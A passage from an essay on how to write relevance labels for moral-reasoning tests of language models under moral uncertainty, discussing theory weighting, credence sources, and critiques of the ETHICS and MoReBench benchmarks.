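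### When relevance depends on the rest of the case

Dietrich and List borrow an example from Amartya Sen. A dinner guest may take one piece of cake, but it is rude to take the biggest. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece is gone, the medium piece is the biggest, so only the small one is polite to take. No fixed ranking of the three pieces gives both results, because the medium and small pieces would have to tie in the first case, and the small one would have to rank higher in the second. Both results are explained by the relational property of being polite, which depends on the other pieces available.

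An option can affect the verdict even if nobody should choose it. In this example, no polite guest would take the big piece, so a test-maker might remove it as an irrelevant detail. But removing it makes the medium piece impermissible.

A similar problem arises when a tester compares verdicts across several pairs of options. Suppose we can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Some people would choose the 10,000 over the one, and the billions over the 10,000, but the one over the billions. These choices look circular, and a test that required consistent rankings would mark them as an error. Dietrich and List show that they can follow from a coherent theory. On this theory, total welfare matters, but it is also disrespectful to let someone die in order to spare others a trivial harm. Helping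 the billions is therefore disrespectful only when curing the dying person is one of the alternatives.

Jonathan Dancy defends *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason for the opposite. In his example, the fact that an action is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it as a protest against a law that interferes in private life. Promises also seem to vary in this way. Many people would say that a promise to help rob a bank gives the person who made it no reason to keep it.

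Dietrich and List express the opposite view, *atomism*, as a condition on the ranking. If S and S′ are sets of properties and T is a set that overlaps with neither, then

S ⊵ S′ if and only if S ∪ T ⊵ S′ ∪ T,

as long as the theory can compare the sets in question. Adding the same further properties to both sides never changes which side wins. The simplest atomistic theories give each property a fixed weight and add the weights up, as Ruth does.

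The dispute affects how much work labeling takes. If promises have a fixed weight, a test-maker who establishes that the promise to the friend is a reason can reuse that finding for other promises and only has to recalculate the verdicts. If Dancy is right, even that finding may not carry over, and each item needs its own judgment. It is safest to attach a relevance label to each item rather than to a word like "promise" wherever it occurs.

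### What a method could weight

A test-maker with a credence in each of several theories could still use those credences to weight three different things: the verdicts on the two versions, the claim that the feature matters, or the act of labeling the item.

To weight verdicts, the test-maker works out what the agent should do in the base version, taking all the theories into account, and then does the same for the variant. The label is "relevant" if the two answers differ. In the appointment case, the test-maker combines the three theories' scores for K and H twice, first with the promise included and then without it.

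The test-maker weights the claim by adding up the credences in the theories on which it is true. The credence that the promise is verdict-relevant is the credence in deontology plus the credence in virtue ethics. Adding these probabilities doesn't require a theory of how to act under moral uncertainty.

These two approaches can give opposite labels. Suppose a man is deciding whether to join a march, and the changed feature is whether the authorities have banned it. Three theories each have a credence of one third. On the first, he should respect the law, so he should join only if the march is legal. On the second, he should join only if it is banned, because the ban is what deserves a protest. On the third, he should stay at home with his sick mother in either case. He should therefore stay at home on the first and third theories if the march is banned, and on the second and third if it is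 legal. Since the majority verdict is the same in both cases, a simple vote labels the ban "irrelevant". The other approach labels it "relevant", because the theories on which the ban changes what he should do have a combined credence of two thirds.

Both labels are calculated correctly. "Irrelevant" is the right label if the test is meant to check whether a model behaves as a morally uncertain person should, but it is misleading if people take it to mean that bans probably don't matter.

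Another approach is to weight the act of labeling. The options are to mark the item "relevant", mark it "irrelevant" or leave it out, and each theory evaluates these as actions by the test-maker. This fits well with the literature on moral uncertainty, which is about choosing actions, and it can account for the possibility that one kind of wrong label does more harm than the other. But the resulting label may not reflect what anyone believes about the case. A consequentialist who thinks the promise is irrelevant to the stipulated appointment might still want to mark it "relevant", because developers could train models on the test, and models that learned to disregard promises would do damage in ordinary cases. A deontologist might object to publishing a label one believes to be false. They would then be debating the test's effects and honesty rather than the case itself, and the label would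 depend on how developers use the test.

Weighting verdicts is the most natural choice for an invariance test, because the test scores verdicts. The credence in the claim is worth publishing next to the label, so that readers notice cases like the march.

### What ETHICS measures

All of these calculations require accurate information about what each theory implies. The best-known attempt to collect such information for language models is the ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Its short scenarios about justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense moral judgment were meant to test basic knowledge of ethics and common human values.

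Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, argue that the ETHICS dataset does not separate the theories it names. Its deontology questions are about following rules, its virtue questions are about identifying character traits, and its utilitarianism questions are about which of two scenarios is more pleasant. But theories of every kind can include all three. A rule utilitarian, for instance, follows rules chosen for their consequences. The theories differ in their structure, meaning what they treat as basic and how they derive the rest.

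In Dietrich and List's terms, ETHICS checks whether a model can recognize properties such as being pleasant or honest, but not whether it knows how a theory ranks them against other properties. A model could answer every pleasantness question correctly without knowing whether pleasure should outweigh keeping a promise, so its answers would not help us fill in any row of the table.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as philosophers, also relabeled 100 random examples from each of the three theory-based categories. They disagreed with the original label in 19% of the utilitarian pairs. They judged that 17% of the utilitarian examples and 8% of the deontological ones needed more context, and that 18% of the deontological ones could be answered just by knowing what is physically impossible. With a sample of 100, the true rate of disagreement on the utilitarian pairs could be from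 about 12% to 28%, and two other philosophers might have disagreed with different labels. Even 12% would be a high error rate for labels used to compute a weighted label.

They suggest that psychological questionnaires about people's moral concerns would be a better basis than moral theories for evaluating AI systems. That may be so if the aim is to describe how a model resembles people. But the questionnaires would not help with relevance labels, because a feature that many people care about may still not matter.

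*JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset, keeps the categories of ETHICS, and its utilitarian part still tests whether a model can judge people's well-being. It excludes examples on which the annotators were split. This is a reasonable way to get clean data, but it probably removes many of the contested features that credence-weighted labels are meant to handle.

### What MoReBench adds

In *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu and colleagues scored the reasoning in a model's answer instead of its verdict. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote over 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might be that the answer considers the risk to an injured climber. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a language model judges whether an answer meets it.

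For a separate set of 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories, the experts received a paragraph defining a theory and wrote criteria for good reasoning within that theory alone. These definitions are much closer to what a label-writer needs than the categories in ETHICS. Under the definition of utilitarianism, for instance, a label-writer would count everyone's welfare equally and set aside personal ties, though the definition leaves open whether welfare means happiness, satisfied preferences or something else. Under the definition of T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, they would consider whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allows the action, comparing the strongest individual complaints without adding up benefits across people.

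Chiu and colleagues gave 14 models the same definitions and asked them to reason accordingly. These are the average scores out of 100 for the models' final answers and for their reasoning traces, the text that a model produces before it answers:

| Theory | Final answers | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 77.4 | 65.9 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 73.5 | 58.0 |
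| Scanlonian contractualism | 73.1 | 62.6 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | 68.8 | 56.7 |

(Contractarianism, in David Gauthier's version, derives morality from the rules that self-interested people would agree to in a fair bargain.)

Chiu and colleagues conclude from the traces that models are better at utilitarian and deontological reasoning than at the alternatives. The final answers support this less strongly, because virtue ethics trails deontology by 4 points there, compared with 8 in the traces. For closed models, the traces are usually summaries, which may leave out considerations that the criteria require. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.0 on its traces and 73.4 on its final answers.

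The theories are also hard to compare because each has its own scenarios and criteria. A low score could mean that the theory is hard for models or that its criteria happened to be demanding. Chiu and colleagues' statistical test shows that the pattern is consistent across the 14 models, but not that another 30 scenarios would produce it again.

A re-examination of the main dataset gives some reason to suspect its criteria. Under *MoReBench*'s instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check the 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against that standard, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to review its proposed changes. After 44% of the criteria were rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

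Many of the original criteria look too narrow. One required an answer to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist with an unclear path forward, which a good answer could omit. But the 44% depends on a strict judge. When Zhu and Lazar had three models judge a sample of the criteria, only 24% were rejected by all three. The rewritten criteria may also be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on them, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2. So the result shows that the original scores were too low, but it is weak evidence of how well the better models reason.

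Zhu and Lazar did not examine the theory-specific scenarios. The instruction about generality also applied to these scenarios, so their criteria may have the same fault, but nobody has reported checking.

A narrow criterion can still be useful for relevance labels. It shows that an expert thought a consideration mattered, even if it may be unfair to require every answer to mention it. In one dilemma, a journalist must decide whether to write an article about a band whose singer faces credible accusations of misconduct. The human criteria included the point that if this journalist refuses, another may write the article anyway. GPT-5.4 left this point out of its own criteria for the case, though it is the same kind of contested feature that arose with Marcus and the facial-recognition job.

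Overall, Zhu and Lazar found that the models' criteria covered 84–89% of the content of the humans' criteria, and that the models contributed more than twice as many unique points. Nearly two thirds of the surplus falls under "practical wisdom or framing", which includes advice such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion and suggesting practical steps. This advice describes what makes an answer good rather than which features of a case matter. On consequences, the humans contributed slightly more unique points than the models, 917 to 878. A test-maker could reasonably use a model to draft a list of candidate features, but should have people add to it.

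The theory-specific part of *MoReBench* is still the best available example of how to collect judgments under different moral theories, because its experts worked from written definitions and stayed within one theory at a time. But it has no shared set of cases. Its 150 scenarios are divided among five theories, so it shows what a Kantian considers important in one dilemma and what a utilitarian considers important in another. Filling in the appointment table with real judgments would require asking experts on every theory about both versions of the same case.

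## Which theories are weighted, and where the credences come from

Even if experts filled in every row of the appointment table, a test-maker would still have to decide how much weight to give each row. From here on, the running example uses credences of 0.40 in consequentialism, 0.35 in deontology and 0.25 in virtue ethics. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any survey or argument. The credence that the promise is verdict-relevant is the combined credence in deontology and virtue ethics, 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

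Anyone publishing a real test would have to defend their credences. They could weight all the theories equally, ask philosophers or the public, or rely on their own considered beliefs.

### Equal weights

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, trained three language models, one each on the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue questions in ETHICS, then combined the models' scores for an action. They weighted the models equally, on the grounds that philosophers support the three theories in roughly equal numbers.

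Equal weights are not neutral, because they depend on how many theories are on the list. With three theories, consequentialism gets a weight of 0.33. *MoReBench* used five, only one of them consequentialist, so equal weights would give consequentialism 0.20 without any new evidence about whether it is true. If the two added theories, contractualism and contractarianism, both treat the promise to the friend as decisive, the credence that the promise is verdict-relevant rises from 0.67 to 0.80.

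### Asking philosophers

The figures in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* come from 2020, when 1,741 philosophers said whether they accepted or leaned toward deontology, consequentialism or virtue ethics. They could endorse more than one. The last column below counts only the philosophers who endorsed exactly one theory and rescales the shares to sum to 1.

| Theory | Endorsed, alone or with others | Endorsed alone | Rescaled |
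|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 32.05% | 19.70% | 0.30 |
| Consequentialism | 30.56% | 21.42% | 0.32 |
| Virtue ethics | 36.99% | 25.04% | 0.38 |

The first column of figures counts some philosophers two or three times and others not at all, so it is a coincidence that the figures add up to nearly 100% (99.6%), as credences should. The rescaled column avoids double counting but leaves out a third of the respondents. These include everyone who finds more than one theory plausible, who may be the people whose views are closest to moral uncertainty.

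Deontology is ahead of consequentialism in one column and behind in the next, so their figures are easy to mix up. Takeshita and colleagues report 32% for consequentialism and 31% for deontology, which reverses the survey's figures. The reversal did not affect their experiment because they used equal weights.

A more serious problem is that the share of philosophers who support a theory is not the probability that the theory is true. If every philosopher had the credences in the running example, all would lean toward consequentialism. A survey would then find 100% support for it, even though each philosopher thought it more likely to be false than true.

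Nor can we easily convert the shares into probabilities. Suppose that one of the three theories is true and that we start out with no preference. Suppose also that each philosopher who endorsed a single theory had a 40% chance of picking the true one and a 30% chance of picking each of the others, independently of everyone else. About 436 of them picked virtue ethics and 373 picked consequentialism, a lead of 63. The odds in favor of virtue ethics over consequentialism would then be

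(0.40 / 0.30)⁶³,

or more than 70 million to one. If philosophers are instead no better than chance at picking the true theory, the odds remain even. The rescaled shares, 0.38 and 0.32, match neither answer. Philosophers read the same books and learn from one another, so their opinions are certainly not independent, and we have no answer key with which to measure their reliability.

A survey could also ask about pairs of cases instead of theories. PhilPapers asked about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. About 63% of philosophers favored diverting it onto a track where it would kill one person, while 22% favored pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. So at least 41% endorsed diverting the trolley without endorsing the push, presumably because they think some difference between the cases matters. The cases differ in several ways, so they would not make a clean test item. But someone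 could ask the same kind of question about Ted's promise, and the answers would be easier to use than a philosopher's general allegiance to deontology, though they would still be shares of supporters rather than credences.

### Bogosian's case for using these shares

In 2017, Kyle Bogosian argued that designers should make machines uncertain about morality, and suggested the share of philosophers who endorse each theory as one possible source of credences. Takeshita and colleagues credit Bogosian with two arguments against building a machine on a single theory. The first is that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and that their discussions can turn into ideological conflict. The second is that when opinion is this divided, any single theory is unlikely to give the right decisions.

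The second argument is persuasive if we already have probabilities. With the running example's credences, a machine that follows consequentialism has a 0.40 chance of being right in the base version of the appointment item, while one that keeps the appointment has a 0.60 chance. But the argument doesn't show that endorsement rates are those probabilities. The first argument doesn't depend on this, because people who must work together may accept a division of influence by number of supporters because it seems fair, whether or not the shares match each theory's probability of being true.

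Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes these two uses of disagreement. A *compromise solution* takes people's conflicting views as input to a fair procedure, as when one friend wants to ski and the other wants to snorkel. An *epistemic solution* treats those views as evidence about what is true, as when two friends disagree about whether the cinema is open. Robinson classifies Bogosian's proposal as epistemic because it assumes there is a correct moral theory.

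A test-maker needs to know whether a label is meant to be a compromise or an estimate of the truth, because that affects whom to ask for credences. If it is a compromise, the people who will live with the tested models have a claim to be consulted, and few of them are philosophers. If it is an estimate of the truth, the test-maker should ask whoever is most likely to be right.

### Asking the public

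Most people do not think of themselves as deontologists or consequentialists, so a survey like the one given to philosophers would not work well. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, instead use a latent class model, a statistical method for finding groups of people who make choices in similar ways. They propose that a few such classes, each with its own moral preferences, can represent the moral differences within a society, and that an AI system's moral uncertainty can reflect those classes. A test-maker could weight each class by its size.

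This has the advantage of starting from people's choices rather than from labels they may not understand. However, a class is a pattern in past choices, and it may not clearly apply to a feature that those choices did not include. For example, if no survey question involved promises, the classes will not settle Ted's case.

Public opinion is also doubtful evidence of moral truth. Robinson points out that, although large groups can be surprisingly accurate at some tasks, a vote would only give us a "folk morality", as inaccurate as folk physics, if finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct theory of physics. We don't know whether ethics resembles physics in this respect. But if most people in a society thought that a drowning child's skin color mattered, a test with labels based on their views would reward models for agreeing.

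### A labeler's own considered belief

The remaining option is for the test-maker to think about the arguments and state a credence. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, remarks that few people would object to an 83% chance that a candidate will win an election, but many would to a 35% chance that utilitarianism is true. The 35% cannot be a frequency, because basic moral claims are not true on some occasions and false on others. If such claims are necessarily true or necessarily false, it cannot be an objective chance either.

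On the simplest reading, a credence describes someone's confidence in a moral theory. Sepielli accepts that people have such degrees of confidence but thinks they are not enough. We would not excuse a Nazi for being very confident in a vile moral view, so it must matter how reasonable the confidence is. Sepielli therefore prefers *epistemic probabilities*. Someone who says "it will probably rain" is talking about the weather, not their own mind, and can be wrong even if they report their confidence accurately. "Utilitarianism is probably false" can likewise be a claim about utilitarianism rather than about the speaker's confidence.

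On this view, a labeler should be able to give reasons for a credence. Suppose we discover that intending a harm as a means is no worse than merely foreseeing it. This removes one argument against pushing the man off the bridge, so pushing is more likely to be right, though not certain to be, because there may be other arguments against it. Similarly, a labeler might raise their credence in utilitarianism because it is simple, and lower it because it implies that Ted should break his promise for one extra unit of good.

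From reasons like these, we can tell whether to raise or lower a credence, but not by how much. Sepielli concedes that it is hard to say what the evidence for a basic moral claim is, since evidence is usually easier to know than the claim it supports, and it is not obvious that some basic moral truths are easier to know than others. I doubt anyone could show that 0.40 is a better credence in consequentialism than 0.45. A labeler can at least give a range instead, as Sepielli suggests for people worried about false precision.

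Reasonable labelers will also disagree about the credences, and if we respond by weighting the labelers, we need credences in them too. Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge discuss this regress in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, their introduction to the journal issue that contained Bogosian's argument. By their account, Bogosian admits that some errors will result but sees no alternative. They reply that one could always keep a human involved in the machine's decisions. This may be good advice for a machine that acts in the world, but it does not help with labels, because a human is already writing them.

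For a first attempt at labeling, I think the best source of credences is the labeler's considered beliefs, with stated reasons. Surveys can then show whether a credence is unusual. About three in ten philosophers endorse consequentialism, so a labeler who gives it a credence of 0.02 ought to have a very good argument.

### Who is on the list

Any theory that the test-maker leaves out has a weight of zero, however well the others are weighted. Leaving a theory out is sometimes plainly right, though it is a moral judgment. For example, some people have believed that skin color affects how much a person's life matters. A labeler who gave that theory even a small credence would have to treat skin color as a contested feature.

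Other omissions are harder to justify. Moral particularists deny that right and wrong depend on general principles in the way that most theories suppose. In the PhilPapers survey, 33.7% of the 984 philosophers who answered a separate question on particularism accepted or leaned toward it, slightly more than endorsed either deontology or consequentialism in the question about theories. Some of these particularists may also be virtue ethicists. But particularism gives labelers no theory from which to calculate scores for the appointment, so they tend to leave it out because it is inconvenient. The survey's three theories also come from Western philosophy, so a test-maker who borrows them leaves out Confucian and Buddhist ethics unless they fit under one of the three.

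A theory's credence should also depend on how broadly the theory is defined. Takeshita and colleagues used the share of philosophers who endorse consequentialism to justify the weight of a model trained on utilitarian questions, since utilitarianism is a kind of consequentialism. But that is a reason to give utilitarianism a lower weight, because it cannot be more probable than consequentialism and some consequentialists reject it. In the running example, the 0.40 goes entirely to a version of consequentialism on which a broken promise is not bad in itself. If a quarter of that credence belonged to versions on which the agent should keep the promise, the credence that the promise is verdict-relevant would rise from 0.60 to 0.70.

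### Is weighting more neutral than picking one theory?

Weighting appeals to people largely because it seems fairer than choosing one theory. If a test-maker labels every item as a utilitarian would, deontologists have no influence on the test and no reason to accept its results. Robinson says it is hard to find anyone who recommends simply picking a theory and applying it despite the disagreement. With weights, everyone whose theory is on the list has some influence, and anyone who dislikes the weights can see them and recalculate the labels.

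Boddington and colleagues doubt that this is neutral. They point out that the method assumes, like one picture of science, that a correct moral theory exists and that each candidate has some probability of being it, and that many moral theorists would contest this assumption. They also argue that asking for a fair way to decide between theories presupposes a shared understanding of fairness. In their view, the question may have become a political one about how to adjudicate between supporters of different theories, instead of how to find the best moral answer.

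Their most interesting objection is that the mathematical approach suits consequentialists better than absolutists. A consequentialist is used to adding up goods and bads, and may see a weighted compromise as more of the same. Someone who believes that one must never kill an innocent person does not think of this rule as having a weight of 0.35. If a procedure allows the killing because other theories outweigh the prohibition, the absolutist will feel that the central claim of their view has been ignored. Yet the absolutist would do no better under a test-maker who picked utilitarianism, and some weighting methods have the opposite fault of letting an absolute prohibition override everything else.

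Robinson also considers the argument that epistemic solutions are biased because they presuppose moral facts. That assumption is contested, since 26% of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey leaned toward moral anti-realism and 62% toward realism. But Robinson replies that it is hard to forbid contested moral assumptions without forbidding all contested assumptions, and then we could decide hardly anything.

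Weighting several moral theories is less one-sided than picking one, but the resulting labels are still not neutral. The method gives no weight to theories the test-maker left out, and it is no less one-sided for people who are unwilling to have their theory weighed against others.

### Credences that change with the situation

So far, each theory has had one credence for every case. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue that the weights should depend on the circumstances, and even on which action an agent is evaluating. They treat credences as a stand-in for the share of people who want an agent to use a given theory. People usually express such preferences about simplified cases with known consequences. Szabo and Modgil argue that an agent should rely less on theories that require predicting consequences when it has too little time or computing power to do so, and less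 on rules in novel situations, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park that bans vehicles.

The example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. Two rooms are on fire, and FROBO can deal with only one of them. The room on the left contains scarce insulin, which could save many diabetics if the blockade continues. In the room on the right is an unconscious patient who will die without help.

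In one version of the example, FROBO is uncertain between two kinds of utilitarianism. Act utilitarianism judges each action by its consequences. Two-level utilitarianism follows established rules where there are any and calculates consequences where there are none. The initial credences c are 0.6 and 0.4. Szabo and Modgil then introduce a factor g(x, t), above 0 and at most 1, for how well theory t can evaluate action x under the circumstances. The adjusted credence in t, for the purpose of evaluating x, is

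cₓ(t) = g(x, t) · c(t) / Σₛ g(x, s) · c(s),

where the sum runs over all the theories s.

FROBO is bad at predicting consequences, so g is 0.1 wherever a theory depends on such predictions. Both theories depend on them for the left room, so the credences are still 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling. For the right room, two-level utilitarianism can rely on a rule about saving lives, so its g is 1. Multiplying each credence by its g gives 0.06 and 0.40, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87.

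| | Credence, left room | Score, left room | Credence, right room | Score, right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted score | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room higher, but the right room has the higher weighted score. This violates the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil prove that some set of contextual factors will reverse a unanimous ranking under MEC whenever one theory gives the worse option a higher score than another theory gives the better option, as with the 3 and the 1 here.

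They do not regard this as a defect and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within separate groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. In a well-known example, four of the six largest departments at the University of California, Berkeley admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. In FROBO's case, the theories correspond to the departments. The left room does better with each theory, but its overall score depends mainly on act utilitarianism, which gives low scores to both rooms.

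This explains the arithmetic well, but I don't think it justifies going to the right room. Berkeley's applicants applied to different departments, so its overall admission rates describe something that happened. FROBO has to act in a world where, by assumption, one of the two theories is correct, and it should go left whether that theory is act utilitarianism or two-level utilitarianism. The probability that each theory is correct cannot depend on which room FROBO is thinking about.

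With any single set of credences, the left room would win by exactly 1 point, because each theory scores it 1 point higher. The reversal also depends on where a theory's zero point is set. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, it still scores the left room 1 point higher, but the weighted scores become 1 for the left and 0 for the right. Under ordinary MEC, a change like this never affects the ranking, because it shifts every option's weighted score by the same amount.

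Doubts about FROBO's predictions seem to belong in the scores. If the blockade may end soon, we should expect the insulin to save fewer lives. Both theories might then prefer to save the patient, so FROBO could reach the same decision without overruling a unanimous verdict. However, a small robot might be unable to recalculate its scores, and trusting some of them less could be a useful shortcut. Szabo and Modgil also say they are not claiming that agents ought to adjust their credences by this formula.

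### Different weights for the two versions of an item

Changing weights would cause trouble for relevance labels even if the weights did not depend on the action. Suppose an agent has made a promise and could break it to help a stranger. Consequentialism and virtue ethics favor helping, and deontology favors keeping the promise. The agent has an hour to decide in the base version and a few seconds in the variant. Each theory's verdict stays the same.

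With the running example's credences, the theories that favor helping have a combined weight of 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 in both versions, so a simple weighted vote labels the time "irrelevant". Now suppose the test-maker multiplies consequentialism's credence by 0.1 in the variant, on the grounds that a hurried agent cannot predict consequences. After rescaling, the credences are about 0.06 for consequentialism, 0.55 for deontology and 0.39 for virtue ethics. The weighted verdict switches to keeping the promise, and the label becomes "relevant". A model that consistently followed any one of the three theories would give the same answer in both versions, so it would be marked wrong on a test that required the answer to change.

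Changing the credences between versions of a test item can also hide a feature that matters under every theory. Suppose that under one theory, with a credence of 0.6, a man should join a march only if it is legal, while under another, with a credence of 0.4, he should join only if it is banned. With fixed credences, the weighted verdict is to join the legal march and avoid the banned one. If the test-maker swaps the credences when the march is banned, the verdict is to join in both versions, and the ban gets the label "irrelevant".

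It is therefore better to fix the credences before writing the two versions and use them for both. A test-maker may still believe that people in a hurry should follow simple rules, and many consequentialists would agree, since hasty calculations often go wrong. But that belief should change consequentialism's verdict on the hurried version, from helping to keeping the promise. Keeping the promise would then have support of 0.75, and the label would again be "relevant", but readers could see which theory makes the time matter and dispute its verdict.

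## Labeling by the most probable theory or by weighted vote

A test-maker who has set the credences needs a rule for turning them into a label. The two simplest rules use each theory's verdict but ignore how strongly the theory supports it.

*My favorite theory* tells the test-maker to follow the single theory with the highest credence. If that theory permits different options in the base version and the variant, the label is "relevant". Otherwise it is "irrelevant". *My favorite option* is a weighted vote. For each option x, the test-maker adds up the credences c(t) in the theories that permit it,

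p(x) = Σ c(t), over all theories t that permit x,

and picks the option with the highest total in each version. The label is "relevant" if the winner changes.

The two rules give opposite labels to the promise in the appointment item. Consequentialism is the most probable theory, at 0.40, and it favors helping the stranger with or without the promise, so My Favorite Theory labels the promise "irrelevant". When there is a promise, keeping the appointment wins the weighted vote by 0.60 to 0.40. Without the promise, all three theories favor helping. The promise changes the winner, so My Favorite Option labels it "relevant".

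Catholic theologians had a similar dispute about people who doubt whether an act is lawful. Probabiliorists held that such a person must follow the more probable opinion, while probabilists allowed any well-supported opinion in favor of liberty, even a less probable one. Tutino, in *Uncertainty in Post-Reformation Catholicism*, describes probabilism as a controversial novelty of the late sixteenth century.

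### Why follow a single theory?

Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, considered an agent whose most plausible ethical system mildly supports an action that a less plausible system strongly condemns. Gracely thought the agent should follow the most plausible system rather than play it safe by avoiding the action, because we cannot compare one system's mild support with another's strong condemnation. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the same rule in 2014.

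In the appointment item, for instance, we can't tell whether deontology's 10-point preference for keeping the promise is stronger than consequentialism's 2-point preference for helping. Following a favorite theory avoids the need for this comparison, but so does taking a weighted vote.

The advantage of My Favorite Theory over the vote is that it gives the whole test a single rationale. Suppose the theories label a three-item test as follows. The labels are stipulated, and some virtue ethicists and deontologists would dispute them.

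| Changed feature | Consequentialism (0.40) | Deontology (0.35) | Virtue ethics (0.25) | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent promised to come | Irrelevant | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant (0.60) |
| Whether a misleading reply to a would-be murderer is literally false | Irrelevant | Relevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant (0.65) |
| Whether a donor gives out of sympathy or to impress the neighbors | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Relevant | Irrelevant (0.75) |

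Each theory disagrees with one of the vote's labels, so if one of the three theories is correct, the vote's answer key must contain a mistake. The consequentialist key has a 0.40 chance of being entirely right. But the vote gets more labels right on average, 2.0 out of 3 (0.60 + 0.65 + 0.75) compared with 1.8 for consequentialism (0.40 + 0.65 + 0.75). The average matters more than the chance of a perfect key because a test score is the sum of individual items.

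A single theory makes a test easier to write and to criticize. The test-maker needs experts on only one theory, and readers can work out the reason for each label from that theory. Using one theory also avoids cases like the march, where a vote labels a ban "irrelevant" although two thirds of the credence is in theories on which the ban matters.

The drawback is that deontology and virtue ethics have no influence on the labels, despite their combined credence of 0.60. The test-maker assigns the same labels as a convinced consequentialist would, while believing that the label on the promise is probably wrong.

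### Ties

Gustafsson and Torpman had to complicate their rule to handle ties. MacAskill and colleagues describe John, who is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either, he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's revised rule, he may not follow a tied theory that he has violated more recently than the other. A test-maker with two tied theories could therefore choose arbitrarily between them for the first contested item, but would then have to label the rest by the same theory.

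The favorite theory may also rank the options equally. Jane's favorite view permits both the foie gras and the risotto, so the simple rule would let her order the foie gras, even though she thinks animal welfare may matter. Gustafsson and Torpman solve this by consulting the next most probable theory whenever the favorite does not settle the choice.

This can make labels oddly sensitive to small differences in the good produced. Suppose a test-maker has a credence of 0.6 in ideal utilitarianism and 0.4 in Ross's view, and Ted can now produce 1,000 units of good by helping either Ed or Belinda. Utilitarianism ranks the two options equally, so the verdict comes from Ross's view, which requires Ted to help Ed if he promised to and permits either choice if he did not. The promise is therefore labeled "relevant". If helping Belinda would produce one extra unit, utilitarianism favors helping her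 whether or not Ted promised to help Ed, and the label changes to "irrelevant".

### Ignoring the stakes

The most common objection applies to both rules. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) imagine someone who is 51% confident that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and 49% confident that it is worse. This person could seriously harm many people to prevent slightly greater harm to others. Refusing would be slightly wrong on the view they favor, but going ahead would be gravely wrong on the other. Under both rules, they should go ahead, which seems reckless.

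Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, points out that this objection assumes it makes sense to compare the stakes on the two views. MacAskill and colleagues reply that such comparisons often do make sense, and defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness, the main rival to both rules.

In another of their cases, Susan, a doctor, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole dose would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, and half a dose would give each of them 49. Susan has a credence of 0.5 that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and 0.5 that it matters as much as human welfare. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on either view, but it avoids the risk of a very serious wrong. MacAskill and Ord think she should split it. Neither rule can recommend splitting the drug, because no view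 she finds plausible permits it.

The case is less damaging to the rules when they are used for labeling. Suppose two versions of it differ in whether half a dose works at all. On the first view, Susan should give the whole dose to Anne in both versions, and on the second, she should give it to Charlotte in both. Both rules therefore label the feature "irrelevant", and it does not change the verdict of any theory under consideration. But a sensible person who shared Susan's uncertainty would split the drug only if half a dose worked. If the test is meant to check whether a model behaves like such a person, scoring by this label would penalize the model for doing so.

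### How to count theories

The label given by my favorite theory also depends on how finely the test-maker divides the theories. Suppose the test-maker splits consequentialism's 0.40 evenly between two versions, one that equates well-being with happiness and one that equates it with satisfied preferences. The split doesn't change what either version implies about the appointment.

| | Credences | Favorite | Label on the promise |
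|---|---|---|---|
| One consequentialist theory | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | Consequentialism | Irrelevant |
| Two consequentialist theories | 0.20, 0.20, 0.35, 0.25 | Deontology | Relevant |

MacAskill and colleagues raise this problem using the example of a woman who has a credence of 0.60 in utilitarianism and 0.40 in a non-consequentialist theory. The rule requires her to kill one person to save ten, but no longer does once she learns that there are two slightly different kinds of utilitarianism and gives each a credence of 0.30.

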